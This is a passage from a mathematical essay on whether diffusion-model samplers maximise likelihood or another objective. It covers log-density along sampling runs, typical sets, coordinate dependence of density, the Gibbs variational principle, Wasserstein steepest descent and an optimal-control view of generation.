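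The score at a noisy item points towards the average of the clean items that could have produced it. *Energy-Tweedie* (Leban, 2025) shows that this depends on the noise being Gaussian. Under Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, the score points approximately towards the geometric median of those clean items. Neither the average nor the geometric median is in general the most probable clean item.

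### The climb and the noise cancel

Langevin dynamics is the simplest case, because its density $p$ stays fixed. Itô's formula gives the change in $\log p$ along a run. It is the chain rule with one extra term for the curvature, which matters because the square of a Brownian increment averages $ds$ and so does not vanish next to the other terms:

$$d \log p(x) = \left( \|\nabla \log p\|^2 + \Delta \log p \right) ds + \sqrt{2}\, \nabla \log p \cdot dw$$

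The term $\|\nabla \log p\|^2$ is the gain from following the score and is never negative. The term $\Delta \log p$ is the effect of the noise. It is negative near a peak, where most random moves lead downhill. The last term averages to zero.

Now average over points that already follow the distribution $p$. Integration by parts gives

$$\int p\, \Delta \log p \; dx = -\int \nabla p \cdot \nabla \log p \; dx = -\int p\, \|\nabla \log p\|^2 \, dx,$$

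so the average loss from the noise equals the average gain from the score, and the expected change in $\log p$ is exactly zero. Stationarity alone implies this, since the average of $\log p$ can't change while the distribution stays the same. Itô's formula adds the mechanism: the score keeps pushing points uphill and the noise keeps knocking them down at the same rate.

For a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, the score is $-x$ and $\Delta \log p = -D$, so the expected rate of change of the log-density at a point $x$ is $\|x\|^2 - D$. The log-density tends to rise at points farther than $\sqrt{D}$ from the centre and fall at closer points. It falls fastest at the mode, where the score is zero and only the noise acts. A run that starts at the mode therefore leaves it, and its mean squared distance from the centre after time $s$ is $D(1 - e^{-2s})$, which reaches half its final value by $s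 \approx 0.35$.

### The reverse SDE and a density that changes

The reverse SDE is harder to judge, because the density changes while the item moves. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, worked out the change in log-density along its runs. If the noising drift is a number $f(t)$ times $x$, then

$$d \log p_t(x_t) = -\left( f(t)\, D + \tfrac{1}{2}\, g(t)^2\, \|\nabla \log p_t\|^2 \right) dt + g(t)\, \nabla \log p_t \cdot d\bar{w}.$$

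The formula involves only the score, so a sampler can keep track of the log-density at almost no extra cost.

In the design that adds noise without rescaling, $f(t) = 0$. Since $dt$ is negative during sampling, the expected change in $\log p_t(x_t)$ is then positive wherever the score is not zero. This supports the idea that sampling climbs towards more probable outputs. But the average of $\log p_t(x_t)$ over all runs is $\int p_t \log p_t \, dx$, or minus the entropy of $p_t$, so it depends only on $p_t$, which the designers fixed when they chose the noising process. The average can therefore rise only because $p_t$ becomes more concentrated as the noise falls. Drawing a new, independent sample from $p_t$ at each noise level would give the same average rise, although no sample would have moved.

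Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution and the added noise has variance $t$, so that $p_t$ is a Gaussian with variance $1 + t$. As sampling reduces $t$ from 99 to 0, the average log-density rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 100 \approx 2.3$ nats per coordinate (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), but the samples get no closer to the mode on average when distance is measured in standard deviations. Under the probability-flow ODE, $x_t$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1+t}$, so a run that starts two standard deviations from the centre stays two standard deviations away at every noise level. Under the reverse SDE, this distance fluctuates, but $x_t/\sqrt{1+t}$ follows stationary Langevin dynamics for a standard Gaussian, up to a change of time variable, so its expected log-density under that Gaussian does not change.

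Even the changing log-density $\log p_t$ does not rise along every run. Under the ODE with $f(t) = 0$, it changes at the rate $-\tfrac{1}{2} g(t)^2 \Delta \log p_t$ as the noise falls, so it decreases wherever neighbouring paths spread apart. With data at −1 and +1, the log-density at zero falls from −1.42 at $\sigma_t = 1$ to −2.23 at $\sigma_t = 0.5$, because the region between the peaks empties. A path that starts very close to zero therefore loses log-density before it turns towards one of the peaks.

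### Descent towards the set of realistic images

The best case for calling the sampler an optimiser uses a different scalar. Permenter and Yuan start from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that realistic images occupy a thin, low-dimensional surface $\mathcal{K}$ inside the space of all pixel arrays. Random noise moves an image off the surface, mostly at right angles to it, because a surface of few dimensions leaves many more directions that lead away from it than along it. Removing the noise is then close to finding the nearest point of $\mathcal{K}$, written $\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{K}}(x)$. The gradient of half the squared distance to $\mathcal{K}$ is

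$$\nabla \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{dist}_{\mathcal{K}}(x)^2 = x - \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{K}}(x),$$

which is what a perfect projection would remove.

They apply this to DDIM, a widely used deterministic sampler that steps from noise level $\sigma_t$ to $\sigma_{t-1}$ by subtracting a fraction of the predicted noise. If the denoiser were an exact projection and the starting distance matched the noise level, each step would be

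$$x_{t-1} = x_t - \left(1 - \frac{\sigma_{t-1}}{\sigma_t}\right) \nabla \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{dist}_{\mathcal{K}}(x_t)^2.$$

This is gradient descent in which the noise schedule sets the step size. The distance to $\mathcal{K}$ would equal $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma_t$ throughout, where $n$ is the number of pixel values, and would reach zero at the end.

Real denoisers only approximate projection, so Permenter and Yuan assume a bound on the error. Let $\hat{x}_0(x,\sigma)$ be the network's estimate of the clean image. They require

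$$\| \hat{x}_0(x,\sigma) - \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{K}}(x) \| \le \eta\, \mathrm{dist}_{\mathcal{K}}(x)$$

for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1, whenever $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$ agrees with the true distance to within a factor $\nu$. With a schedule that lowers the noise slowly enough, they prove that a step of size $\beta$ multiplies the distance by a factor between $1 - \beta(1+\eta)$ and $1 - \beta(1-\eta)$. The distance therefore falls at every step.

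The assumption is plausible at low noise because of the right-angle argument, and at high noise because $\mathcal{K}$ is so far away that any average of the data lies in nearly the same direction as the nearest point. In practical models, the starting distance is usually 50 to 100 times the diameter of the training set. At intermediate noise, an item can be halfway between two images, where the nearest point and the average differ a great deal, and Permenter and Yuan have no guarantee there. They checked 10,000 DDIM runs with the ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10 and found small relative errors at every step. Their analysis also led to a sampler that combines successive denoiser outputs to estimate the gradient better. They report that it achieved state-of-the-art quality scores with 5 to 10 evaluations of the network.

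So the distance to $\mathcal{K}$ is a scalar that falls along each run, at least approximately, and that every finished output minimises. It separates photographs from static, but it is zero everywhere on $\mathcal{K}$, so it doesn't rank any realistic image above another. If a dataset contains nine cats for every dog, a procedure that always returned the same dog would minimise the distance just as well as a correct sampler.

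The distance objective is in fact closely related to the log-density. When $\mathcal{K}$ is a finite set of equally common images, Permenter and Yuan show that the ideal denoiser follows the gradient of a smoothed squared distance,

$$-\sigma^2 \log \sum_{x_0 \in \mathcal{K}} \exp\left( -\frac{\|x - x_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2} \right).$$

Up to a constant, the scaled objective is $-\sigma^2$ times the log-density of the noisy data. If the data are spread over a continuous surface, a log-density difference of 1,000 nats between two points on it contributes only $1000\,\sigma^2$ to the objective. As the noise goes to zero, this contribution vanishes and the objective depends only on the distance to the surface.

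If $\mathcal{K}$ is the finite training set, exact minimisation always returns a training image, and any new image counts as a failure. For the objective to describe generation, $\mathcal{K}$ has to include images outside the training set, and only how the network generalises determines which ones.

### A sequence of changing problems

*RODS*, a method for reducing errors such as malformed hands, keeps the log-density but lets the objective move. In Tian, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RODS*, the model for sampling is the continuation method, a standard way to minimise a function with many local minima. One adds a strong smoothing term, solves the easy problem that results, and then weakens the term step by step, starting each new problem from the last solution. In diffusion, noise does the smoothing. Write $E_t(x) = -\log p_t(x)$ for the energy at noise level $t$, with $t$ now the standard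 deviation of the noise. One Euler step of the ODE, the simplest numerical step, is

$$x_{t - \Delta t} = x_t - t\,\Delta t\, \nabla E_t(x_t),$$

which is one step of gradient descent on $E_t$. (Tian and colleagues leave out the factor $t$, which only changes the step size.) The next step descends $E_{t-\Delta t}$, and so on down to $E_0$.

Each step is a descent step. The theorems show that the problems change continuously and that one step approximately solves a local version of each, with a penalty for moving far. They do not show that the run ends at a minimum of $E_0$, and for Gaussian data it doesn't. In that case, every $E_t$ has its minimum at zero, so a method that solved even one of the problems would reach the mode and stay there.

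A continuation method finds a better minimum when it solves each problem more accurately, whereas solving a diffusion sampler's ODE more accurately can move the outputs away from the most probable point. For example, suppose the data are standard normal and the sampler starts at $t = 80$. A single Euler step to $t = 0$ gives outputs with a standard deviation of about 0.01, almost exactly at the mode. Two steps, with a stop at $t = 1$, give about 0.5. As the steps become finer, the standard deviation approaches the correct value of 1.

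Tian and colleagues use the optimisation view to find steps where the score field changes abruptly and to adjust those steps. On datasets of faces, animal faces and hands, they report detecting over 70 per cent of malformed outputs and correcting more than 25 per cent. A method can use the geometry of the score field this way even if its outputs don't minimise anything.

### Where samples lie in high dimensions

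An accurate sampler almost never returns the most probable output. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about $10^{-222}$. A typical sequence contains about 600 heads. Each such sequence is far less probable than all heads, but there are so many of them that one of them almost always occurs.

Gaussian noise behaves the same way. For a 256 by 256 colour image, the sampler starts from a standard Gaussian vector with 196,608 entries. The density is highest at the zero vector, but the squared length of a sample is a sum of 196,608 squared normal draws, each with mean 1, so samples lie near radius $\sqrt{196{,}608} \approx 443$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The log-density at radius $r$ is $r^2/2$ below its peak. A typical sample is therefore about 98,304 nats below the peak, which means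 the density at the zero vector is about $10^{42{,}693}$ times the density at a typical sample.

Volume explains the discrepancy. The amount of space near radius $r$ grows like $r^{D-1}$ while the density shrinks like $e^{-r^2/2}$, and the product peaks very sharply near $r = \sqrt{D}$. The typical set is the region that holds nearly all the probability. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on steering video models, defines it for Gaussian noise as the vectors $\varepsilon$ with

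$$\left| -\tfrac{1}{D} \log p(\varepsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log(2\pi e) \right| \le \delta,$$

where $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e) \approx 1.42$ is the entropy of a single coordinate and $\delta$ is a small tolerance.

A vector with a typical log-density may still not look like noise, and *StressDream* adds that typical samples also share many other statistics. The vector whose entries are all 1 has radius $\sqrt{D}$ and meets the definition exactly, but as an image it is a patch of a single colour. It would therefore also be wrong to say that the sampler seeks the typical log-density, because no function of the log-density alone can distinguish that patch from a genuine sample.

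### Images denser than any sample

Karczewski and colleagues looked for the high-density images that ordinary sampling misses. They first derived an equation that follows the most probable continuation from a given noisy image. The exact version is impractical because it needs the inverse of a huge matrix of second derivatives at each step, which they estimate would multiply the computation by about 6,000 for CIFAR-10 and by about 400,000 for 256-by-256 images. The most probable point can also jump as the noise falls, and no continuous path can follow it when it does. In their example, a mixture of three Gaussians, it jumps from −1.81 to 0.86.

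Their practical sampler removes the noise from the reverse SDE and leaves the drift as it was:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(t)\, x - g(t)^2\, \nabla \log p_t(x)$$

The noise-free reverse SDE differs from the probability-flow ODE only in using the full score rather than half of it, but this makes it favour dense regions instead of sampling correctly. For the Gaussian data with variance $1 + t$, starting at $t = 99$, the ODE gives outputs with standard deviation 1, while the noise-free reverse SDE gives 0.1. For Gaussian data, the noise-free reverse SDE finds the most probable clean item behind a noisy one, up to a small error, and this item is also the average. This is not guaranteed for other data, so Karczewski and colleagues tested it.

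They ran an ordinary sampler down to a chosen noise level and then switched to the noise-free equation. On CIFAR-10, they compared each result with 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy image. None of the ordinary completions had a higher likelihood at any of the noise levels they tried. They then tested pretrained models of faces, churches and 64-by-64 ImageNet pictures. For a fair comparison, they calculated the likelihood of both kinds of sample with the probability-flow ODE. The images from the noise-free equation again had higher likelihoods on average for every model and switching point.

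These images looked worse. Switching at high noise produced nearly blank images, switching at moderate noise produced what look like cartoon drawings, and switching at low noise produced blurry photographs. The training sets contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which runs the diffusion process on compressed codes rather than pixels, behaved similarly.

Blurring real photographs also raised their likelihood. Karczewski and colleagues applied seven strengths of blur, from none to very strong, to 192 test photographs of faces, and more blur always meant higher likelihood. Across the resulting 1,344 images, the model's log-likelihood had a 97 per cent correlation with the amount of information in the image, measured by the size of the compressed PNG file. Smaller files had higher likelihoods. The figure probably overstates how closely the two measures agree for ordinary photographs. Blur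 both shrinks the file and raises the likelihood, so a set that runs from sharp pictures to very blurred ones would show a high correlation even if the measures agreed poorly among the sharp pictures.

All these likelihoods may be inaccurate, because the noise-free sampler produces images unlike the network's training data, where its score may be wrong. Such an error could inflate the density of a cartoon, but it is less likely to explain the densities of the blurred photographs. The results also fit the general coding principle that the most efficient code gives the most probable items the shortest descriptions, since plain images have short descriptions.

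The experiments therefore contradict the claim that ordinary sampling maximises likelihood. With a small change to the sampler, the same network can produce images with much higher likelihood than those the ordinary sampler returns in practice. Karczewski and colleagues conclude that good image generation has to avoid the densest regions as well as the sparse ones. Avoiding sparse regions is one proposed explanation for the success of guidance, a technique that usually makes outputs less varied.

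### Learned densities of photographs

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found that typical photographs do not all have nearly the same log-density, although the Gaussian calculation might suggest that they would. They trained a network to output a log-density directly for greyscale ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Fitting the score alone leaves the relative heights of separate peaks undetermined, because no data lie between them. Guth and colleagues therefore added a second loss that fits how fast the log-density changes with the noise level. At high noise the peaks merge, so their relative heights can be worked out from the noisier densities that connect them. At the highest noise the density is close to a known Gaussian, which fixes the overall constant.

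Over 50,000 test images, the densities spanned a ratio of about $10^{14{,}000}$, whereas 50,000 samples from a standard Gaussian with the same 4,096 dimensions would span roughly $10^{170}$. Images from both extremes can appear in the same collection only if the low-density regions are larger by nearly the same factor. So the simple picture of a thin shell at one log-density is wrong for photographs. The argument from volume still holds, but the trade-off between density and volume extends over a wide range of densities.

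Guth and colleagues found that the photographs with the highest estimated density showed small objects on blank, often white backgrounds, while those with the lowest were full of fine texture. A uniformly grey image had a higher density than any of the example photographs they display. Reducing a picture's contrast raised its log-density, while changing its brightness made little difference, so gradient ascent on log-density would presumably remove a photograph's contrast. Karczewski and colleagues estimated density differently and also found that plain images had the highest values.

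Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave almost the same log-density to each picture, so the values are unlikely to depend on the particular training images, though both networks could share an error. On an artificial mixture with a known density, the method recovered that density. Guth and colleagues say they have no theoretical guarantee of accuracy for real images. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026), a study of what makes synthetic images useful for training vision models, relies on the finding that log-densities vary widely but does not present it as a new measurement.

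The estimated entropy corresponds to about $10^{5{,}180}$ ImageNet-like pictures among the $10^{9{,}860}$ possible pictures of that size. A correct sampler spreads its outputs over all the ImageNet-like pictures, while a maximiser would return only one.

In the same experiments, dense pictures had low-dimensional surroundings, as the manifold hypothesis requires, but the surroundings of highly textured pictures had nearly the full 4,096 dimensions, even at fairly large scales. Much of the noise added to a textured picture therefore lies along the set of realistic images rather than at right angles to it. This weakens Permenter and Yuan's distance argument for low noise when the picture is textured, but their measurements on CIFAR-10 do not depend on that argument.

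*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to restoring damaged images. The researchers used the model's explicit log-density to accept or reject proposed moves, which made sampling more accurate. They could have used it to search for the single most probable restoration, but did not.

### The ranking depends on the coordinates

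Suppose a sampler did find the point of highest density. Which point that is would depend on how someone had chosen to write the data down. Let $x$ follow a standard normal distribution, and record $y = e^x$ instead. The new density is

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{1}{y\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left( -\tfrac{1}{2} (\ln y)^2 \right).$$

Setting the derivative of the log density of $y$ to zero gives $\ln y = -1$, so the mode is at $y = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, which corresponds to $x = -1$. The mode of $x$ is at $x = 0$, which corresponds to $y = 1$. The density of $x$ is higher at $x = 0$ than at $x = -1$ (0.40 versus 0.24), but the density of $y$ is lower at $y = 1$ than at $y = e^{-1}$ (0.40 versus 0.66).

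Sampling avoids this problem because drawing $x$ and then taking the exponential gives the same distribution as drawing $y$ directly. Maximising the density of $x$ and then taking the exponential, however, gives a different answer from maximising the density of $y$.

The general rule is the change-of-variables formula. For an invertible map $h$ with Jacobian matrix $Jh$,

$$p_{h(X)}(h(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|\det Jh(x)|}.$$

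A change of coordinates lowers density where it stretches space and raises it where it squeezes space. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) examines what this means for software that flags low-density inputs as abnormal, and proves that the choice of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. If a density is positive everywhere on a convex space, then for any continuous function that stays above some positive number, rescaling a single dimension can give coordinates in which each point's density equals the function's value at that point. Other coordinates make the density uniform, so every point ties. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged.

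The choice of units also affects whether log-density appears to rise during a run. The noising designs with and without rescaling can describe the same run and produce identical finished images, with each noisy image multiplied by a number that depends only on the noise level. For standard Gaussian data with 196,608 dimensions and a starting noise of standard deviation 80, the average log-density without rescaling rises by about 860,000 nats during sampling. With rescaling, it doesn't change, because the noisy data follow a standard Gaussian at every noise level.

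A utility function is defined on the outcomes themselves, so relabelling an outcome must not change its rank. Log-density fails this condition unless we fix one set of coordinates. The model's own coordinates are an obvious choice, but some models use pixels and others use compressed codes, and the two may rank the same photographs differently. The ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because the factor $|\det Jh|$ cancels. In the design that shrinks items, the ODE ascends such a ratio at each instant, that of $p_t$ to the density of pure noise. As Le Lan and Dinh point out, a ratio requires an explicit choice of the second density, and the ranking depends on that choice.

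The most probable image can depend on the file format, even though stored images are discrete. With 8 bits per pixel value there are finitely many images, so each has a probability rather than a density, and relabelling them changes no probabilities. The most probable image is therefore well defined for a given format, but Le Lan and Dinh argue that the choice of categories still matters. Suppose that one image has probability 0.3 and two others, which differ by an invisible change in shade, have 0.2 each. A coarser format merges those two into one image with probability 0.4, making it the most probable.

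## Quantities that a whole distribution can maximise

No single output of a correct sampler has to be the best of anything, but the proportions in which outputs appear can still be optimal. Several exact results of this kind apply to diffusion models. Most of them use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution $q$ lies from another distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q, p) = \int q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\, dx$$

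It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It depends on the ratio of two densities, so, unlike the log-density, it keeps its value under a change of coordinates.

### The Gibbs variational principle

Suppose every outcome $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, and let $b$ be a base distribution, such as the output of a model before anyone has asked it for anything in particular. Give each distribution $q$ the value

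$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q, b),$$

where the positive number $\beta$ is the price of departing from the base. The Gibbs variational principle states that exactly one distribution maximises $J$, namely the base reweighted by an exponential of the reward:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{b(x) \exp(r(x)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int b(x) \exp(r(x)/\beta)\, dx$$

Such a reweighted base is called a tilted distribution. To prove the principle, take logarithms of this formula, which gives $r = \beta \log (q^*/b) + \beta \log Z$, and substitute the result into $J$:

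$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q, q^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $q$. It is zero at $q = q^*$ and lowers the value everywhere else.

For example, take three outcomes with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. Multiplying the base probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$ gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing these by their sum, 2.79, gives the tilted distribution.

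| Distribution | Probabilities | Expected reward | KL from the base | Value $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Tilted | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Always the third outcome | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

Always choosing the outcome with the highest reward scores lower on this objective than leaving the base distribution unchanged. The optimal distribution returns the worst outcome 18 per cent of the time. But at $\beta = 0.1$, the tilted distribution gives the third outcome a probability above 99.99 per cent, so a small $\beta$ approaches pure reward maximisation. Because the KL term depends on $q$ itself and is not an average of fixed numbers attached to the outcomes, it is an open question whether expected utility theory allows such a preference.

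Dai and Du derive the same exponential form from a constraint instead of a penalty. They maximise entropy among all distributions with a given average of some feature, which they note is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from a uniform base. In the table, the tilted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base of all distributions with an expected reward of 1.35.

A correct diffusion sampler fits this scheme, with a uniform base over a bounded range of pixel values, the log-density of the data, $\log p_0(x)$, as the reward, and $\beta = 1$. Up to a constant, $J(q)$ is then the expected log-density plus the entropy of $q$, and its maximum is at $q = p_0$. The entropy term keeps the optimal distribution from collapsing onto the mode. For standard Gaussian data, halving the spread of the outputs raises the expected log-density by 0.375 nats per coordinate but lowers the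 entropy by 0.693.

However, the reward is not unique. Dai and Du note that any energy-based model can be rewritten as a tilt of a different base, with the energy changed to match. If the base is the data distribution, the reward that makes a correct sampler optimal is a constant, so the same outputs are consistent with both a reward of $\log p_0$ and no reward.

The inferred reward also depends on how one measures departure from the base. Dai and Du show that the exponential tilt is specific to the KL divergence and that other divergences produce other families of distributions. If the penalty is half the average squared relative change in probability, the tilted distribution in the table is optimal for rewards of 0, 0.62 and 2.29 instead of 0, 1 and 2, so the rewards keep their order but are spaced differently.

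### Noising as steepest descent

Other results concern the path that a distribution takes. Consider the noising process that shrinks items while adding noise, with time scaled so that the equation is as simple as possible:

$$dx = -x\, dt + \sqrt{2}\, dw$$

Its final distribution is the standard Gaussian $\pi$. Physicists associate a process like this with a free energy, which is the average energy of the points minus their entropy:

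$$F(p) = \int \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2\, p(x)\, dx + \int p(x) \log p(x)\, dx$$

$F(p)$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(p, \pi)$ up to a constant. The Gaussian minimises $F$, by the Gibbs principle with a uniform base and a reward of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$.

Mathematicians already knew that noising lowers the free energy. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998), in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, proved that it does so by steepest descent. "Steepest" means the largest fall for a given distance travelled, so the claim requires a distance between distributions. They used the Wasserstein distance $d$, which is the smallest root-mean-square displacement that turns one distribution into the other. They then constructed a sequence of distributions in which each one minimises

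$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d(p_{\text{previous}},\, p)^2 + h\, F(p).$$

The minimiser balances lower free energy against the distance moved. As the step size $h$ goes to zero, the sequence converges to the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation.

One can check this by hand for one-dimensional Gaussians with mean zero. The Wasserstein distance between two of them is the difference in their standard deviations, and the free energy at standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 - \log \sigma$ plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

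$$\frac{\sigma - \sigma_{\text{previous}}}{h} = -\sigma + \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

In the limit of small steps, the variance therefore changes at the rate $2(1 - \sigma^2)$. The noising equation gives the same rate, because shrinkage removes variance at the rate $2\sigma^2$ and noise adds it at the rate 2.

Vuong and colleagues derive the velocity of the individual points. If points move with velocity $v(x)$, the free energy changes at the rate

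$$\int v(x) \cdot \left( x + \nabla \log p(x) \right) p(x)\, dx.$$

For a given mean squared speed, the divergence from the Gaussian falls fastest when $v$ points opposite to the bracket everywhere. This gives $v = -x - \nabla \log p$, which is the velocity of the probability-flow ODE in the noising direction. According to *Generative Modelling with Tensor Train approximations of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations* (Sommer, Gruhlke and colleagues, 2024), the divergence then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2t}$, so by $t = 5$ it is below 1/20,000 of its starting value, if that was finite.

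Whether a path of densities is steepest descent of the free energy depends on how the distance between densities is measured. When noise enters without any shrinking, the path is steepest descent of minus the entropy under the Wasserstein distance. Jordan and colleagues mention that the same path is also steepest descent of $\tfrac{1}{2}\int \|\nabla p\|^2 dx$, a measure of how jagged the density is, if the distance is the ordinary squared difference between densities.

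### Generation runs the descent backwards

The probability-flow ODE follows the noising path in reverse, so the distribution's free energy increases during generation, again by the steepest route. *The probability flow ODE is provably fast* (2023) derives the ODE this way but uses the derivation only for interpretation. *Geometry of Score Based Generative Models* (2023) states a similar theorem for the reverse SDE and describes generation as moving away from the Gaussian.

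This is an exact result that the free energy rises throughout generation, but the data distribution does not maximise the free energy, because it has no maximum. Squeezing a distribution towards a point raises it without limit, and so does shifting the distribution away from the origin. If the data are Gaussian with variance 0.25, then $\mathrm{KL}(p_t, \pi)$ is 0.32 at $t = 0$, where sampling stops because the schedule ends. The formulas for this example still make sense slightly beyond that point, and continuing to $t = -0.1$ would raise the divergence to 0.78.

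The start of generation is also a problem for this reading. The Gaussian minimises the free energy, so the slope there is zero, and a sampler that followed the slope from an exact Gaussian would never move. The direction comes from the learned score, which describes the slight difference between $p_T$ and the Gaussian. For example, if two datasets have variances of 0.25 and 4, their noisy versions at $t = 5$ have variances of 0.99997 and 1.00014. The generating velocity is then about $-0.00003\,x$ for the narrow dataset and $+0.00014\,x$ for the wide one, and these tiny velocities grow until the outputs have variances of 0.25 and 4.

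Both models ascend the same free-energy functional. A model of cat photographs and a model of galaxy images with the same number of pixels also ascend it, because it depends only on the noising process. The functional therefore can't represent which images either model is more likely to produce.

Vuong and colleagues nevertheless argue that this is the better way to understand diffusion models. In their view, training fits a network to the velocity of the steepest-descent flow instead of learning a score for the reverse SDE. They give three main reasons: the probability-flow ODE can be derived without Anderson's theorem on reversing a stochastic process, equal weighting of all noise levels in training becomes natural, and a network whose output is not a gradient can still move the density correctly.

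The simplification is real if one only wants the ODE and its densities, and Vuong and colleagues make no claim about individual paths. The other two reasons are weaker. Denoising diffusion probabilistic models give equal weight to errors in the predicted noise, which is the score multiplied by $-\sigma_t$. The usual training therefore does not weight velocity errors equally. An error at $\sigma_t = 0.1$ counts only a hundredth as much as the same error at $\sigma_t = 1$.

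The target velocity and the score are both gradients, so a network whose output has a rotating component, and is therefore not a gradient, misses both by the same amount. A rotation that leaves the density unchanged is also harmless under the reverse SDE. Vuong and colleagues acknowledge that their account describes the same computations as ordinary score matching followed by the ODE.

### The reverse SDE and a moving target

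The reverse SDE has a distributional objective that the ODE lacks. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2026), in *First-Order Stationarity of Reverse Diffusions*, study what happens when the sampler starts from the wrong distribution but uses the exact score. Let $q$ be the distribution that the sampler should have at some moment and $p$ the one it does have. Under the reverse SDE,

$$\frac{d}{ds}\, \mathrm{KL}(p, q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_p \left\| \nabla \log \frac{p}{q} \right\|^2,$$

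where $s$ is the time elapsed since generation began. The right-hand side is never positive, so the divergence never rises, even though $q$ keeps changing. It corresponds to the rule that gradient descent lowers a function at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. Under the ODE the divergence stays exactly constant, because the ODE moves every starting distribution by the same map.

With standard Gaussian data, the correct distribution is a standard Gaussian at every noise level. If the sampler starts with variance 4 instead of 1, the divergence is 0.81. After one unit of time, the reverse SDE has reduced it to 0.03. The ODE leaves every point in place, so its outputs still have variance 4.

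The reverse SDE therefore corrects errors, but sometimes very slowly. Suppose the data form two narrow, widely separated peaks of equal weight and the sampler has 90 per cent of its points in one of them. The divergence is about 0.37, yet the squared gradient on the right-hand side is nearly zero, because $p$ is a constant multiple of $q$ within each peak. Chen and colleagues compare this with an optimiser at a flat spot that is not a minimum. For samplers with finite steps, they bound the average squared gradient by the starting error divided by the running time, plus an error that shrinks with the step size. These bounds also assume an exact score.

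If the sampler starts correctly, $p$ equals $q$ throughout, so there is no gap between them to reduce. The objective then describes how the sampler would respond to a disturbance. The noising schedule and the data, not the objective, make the target move from noise to photographs.

### Generation as optimal control

Berner, Richter and Ullrich (2022), in *An optimal control perspective on diffusion-based generative modeling*, give the sampler an explicit cost to minimise. Optimal control is the theory of steering a system as cheaply as possible. For the noising process above, the system to steer is

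$$dx = \left( x + \sqrt{2}\, u \right) ds + \sqrt{2}\, dw,$$

where $u$ is the steering force, which may depend on the current item and the time. Without steering, points drift away from the origin and spread out. The controller chooses $u$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \int_0^T \tfrac{1}{2} \|u\|^2\, ds \; - \log p_0(x_{\text{end}}) \right].$$

The integral is a running cost for steering. The other term is a terminal cost, which is high if the finished item $x_{\text{end}}$ has a low density under the data distribution. The data distribution enters the problem only through this terminal cost. (Berner and colleagues also include the divergence of the drift in the running cost, but here it is a constant and does not affect the best choice of $u$.)

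Control theorists solve such problems with a value function $V(x,t)$, the least expected cost still to come for an item $x$ at noise level $t$. To find it, start from the Fokker–Planck equation of the noising process in $D$ dimensions,

$$\partial_t p_t = \Delta p_t + x \cdot \nabla p_t + D\, p_t,$$

and substitute $p_t = e^{-V}$. The equation for the density turns into

$$\partial_t V = \Delta V + x \cdot \nabla V - \|\nabla V\|^2 - D.$$

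This is a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the type of equation that value functions satisfy. The squared term is the result of choosing the best steering at each point, since

$$\min_u \left\{ \tfrac{1}{2}\|u\|^2 + \sqrt{2}\, u \cdot \nabla V \right\} = -\|\nabla V\|^2.$$

The minimum occurs at $u = -\sqrt{2}\,\nabla V = \sqrt{2}\,\nabla \log p_t$. So the value function is minus the log-density, up to a term that depends only on $t$, and the optimal steering force is a multiple of the score. Putting this force into the controlled equation gives $x + 2 \nabla \log p_t$, the same drift as in the reverse SDE.

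The steering cost keeps sampling from seeking the mode, even though the terminal cost is $-\log p_0$. The table shows this for one-dimensional standard Gaussian data by comparing three linear steering rules over one unit of time, each starting from the correct distribution.

| Steering force | Steering cost | Terminal cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.81 | 7.81 |
| $-\sqrt{2}\,x$ (from the score) | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.42 |
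| $-5\sqrt{2}\,x$ | 4.01 | 0.97 | 4.99 |

Steering five times as hard concentrates the outputs near the mode, with a variance of one ninth. This lowers the terminal cost by 0.45 but raises the steering cost by 3.01.

The control problem is the Gibbs principle applied to whole runs. By Girsanov's theorem, a standard result on changing the drift of a random process, the expected steering cost equals the KL divergence between the distribution of steered runs and that of unsteered runs from the same starting points. The unsteered process is the base, the reward is $\log p_0(x_{\text{end}})$, and $\beta$ is 1. The controller is optimal only on average, because each run contains fresh noise that it cannot cancel, and two runs from the same starting point can have very different costs.

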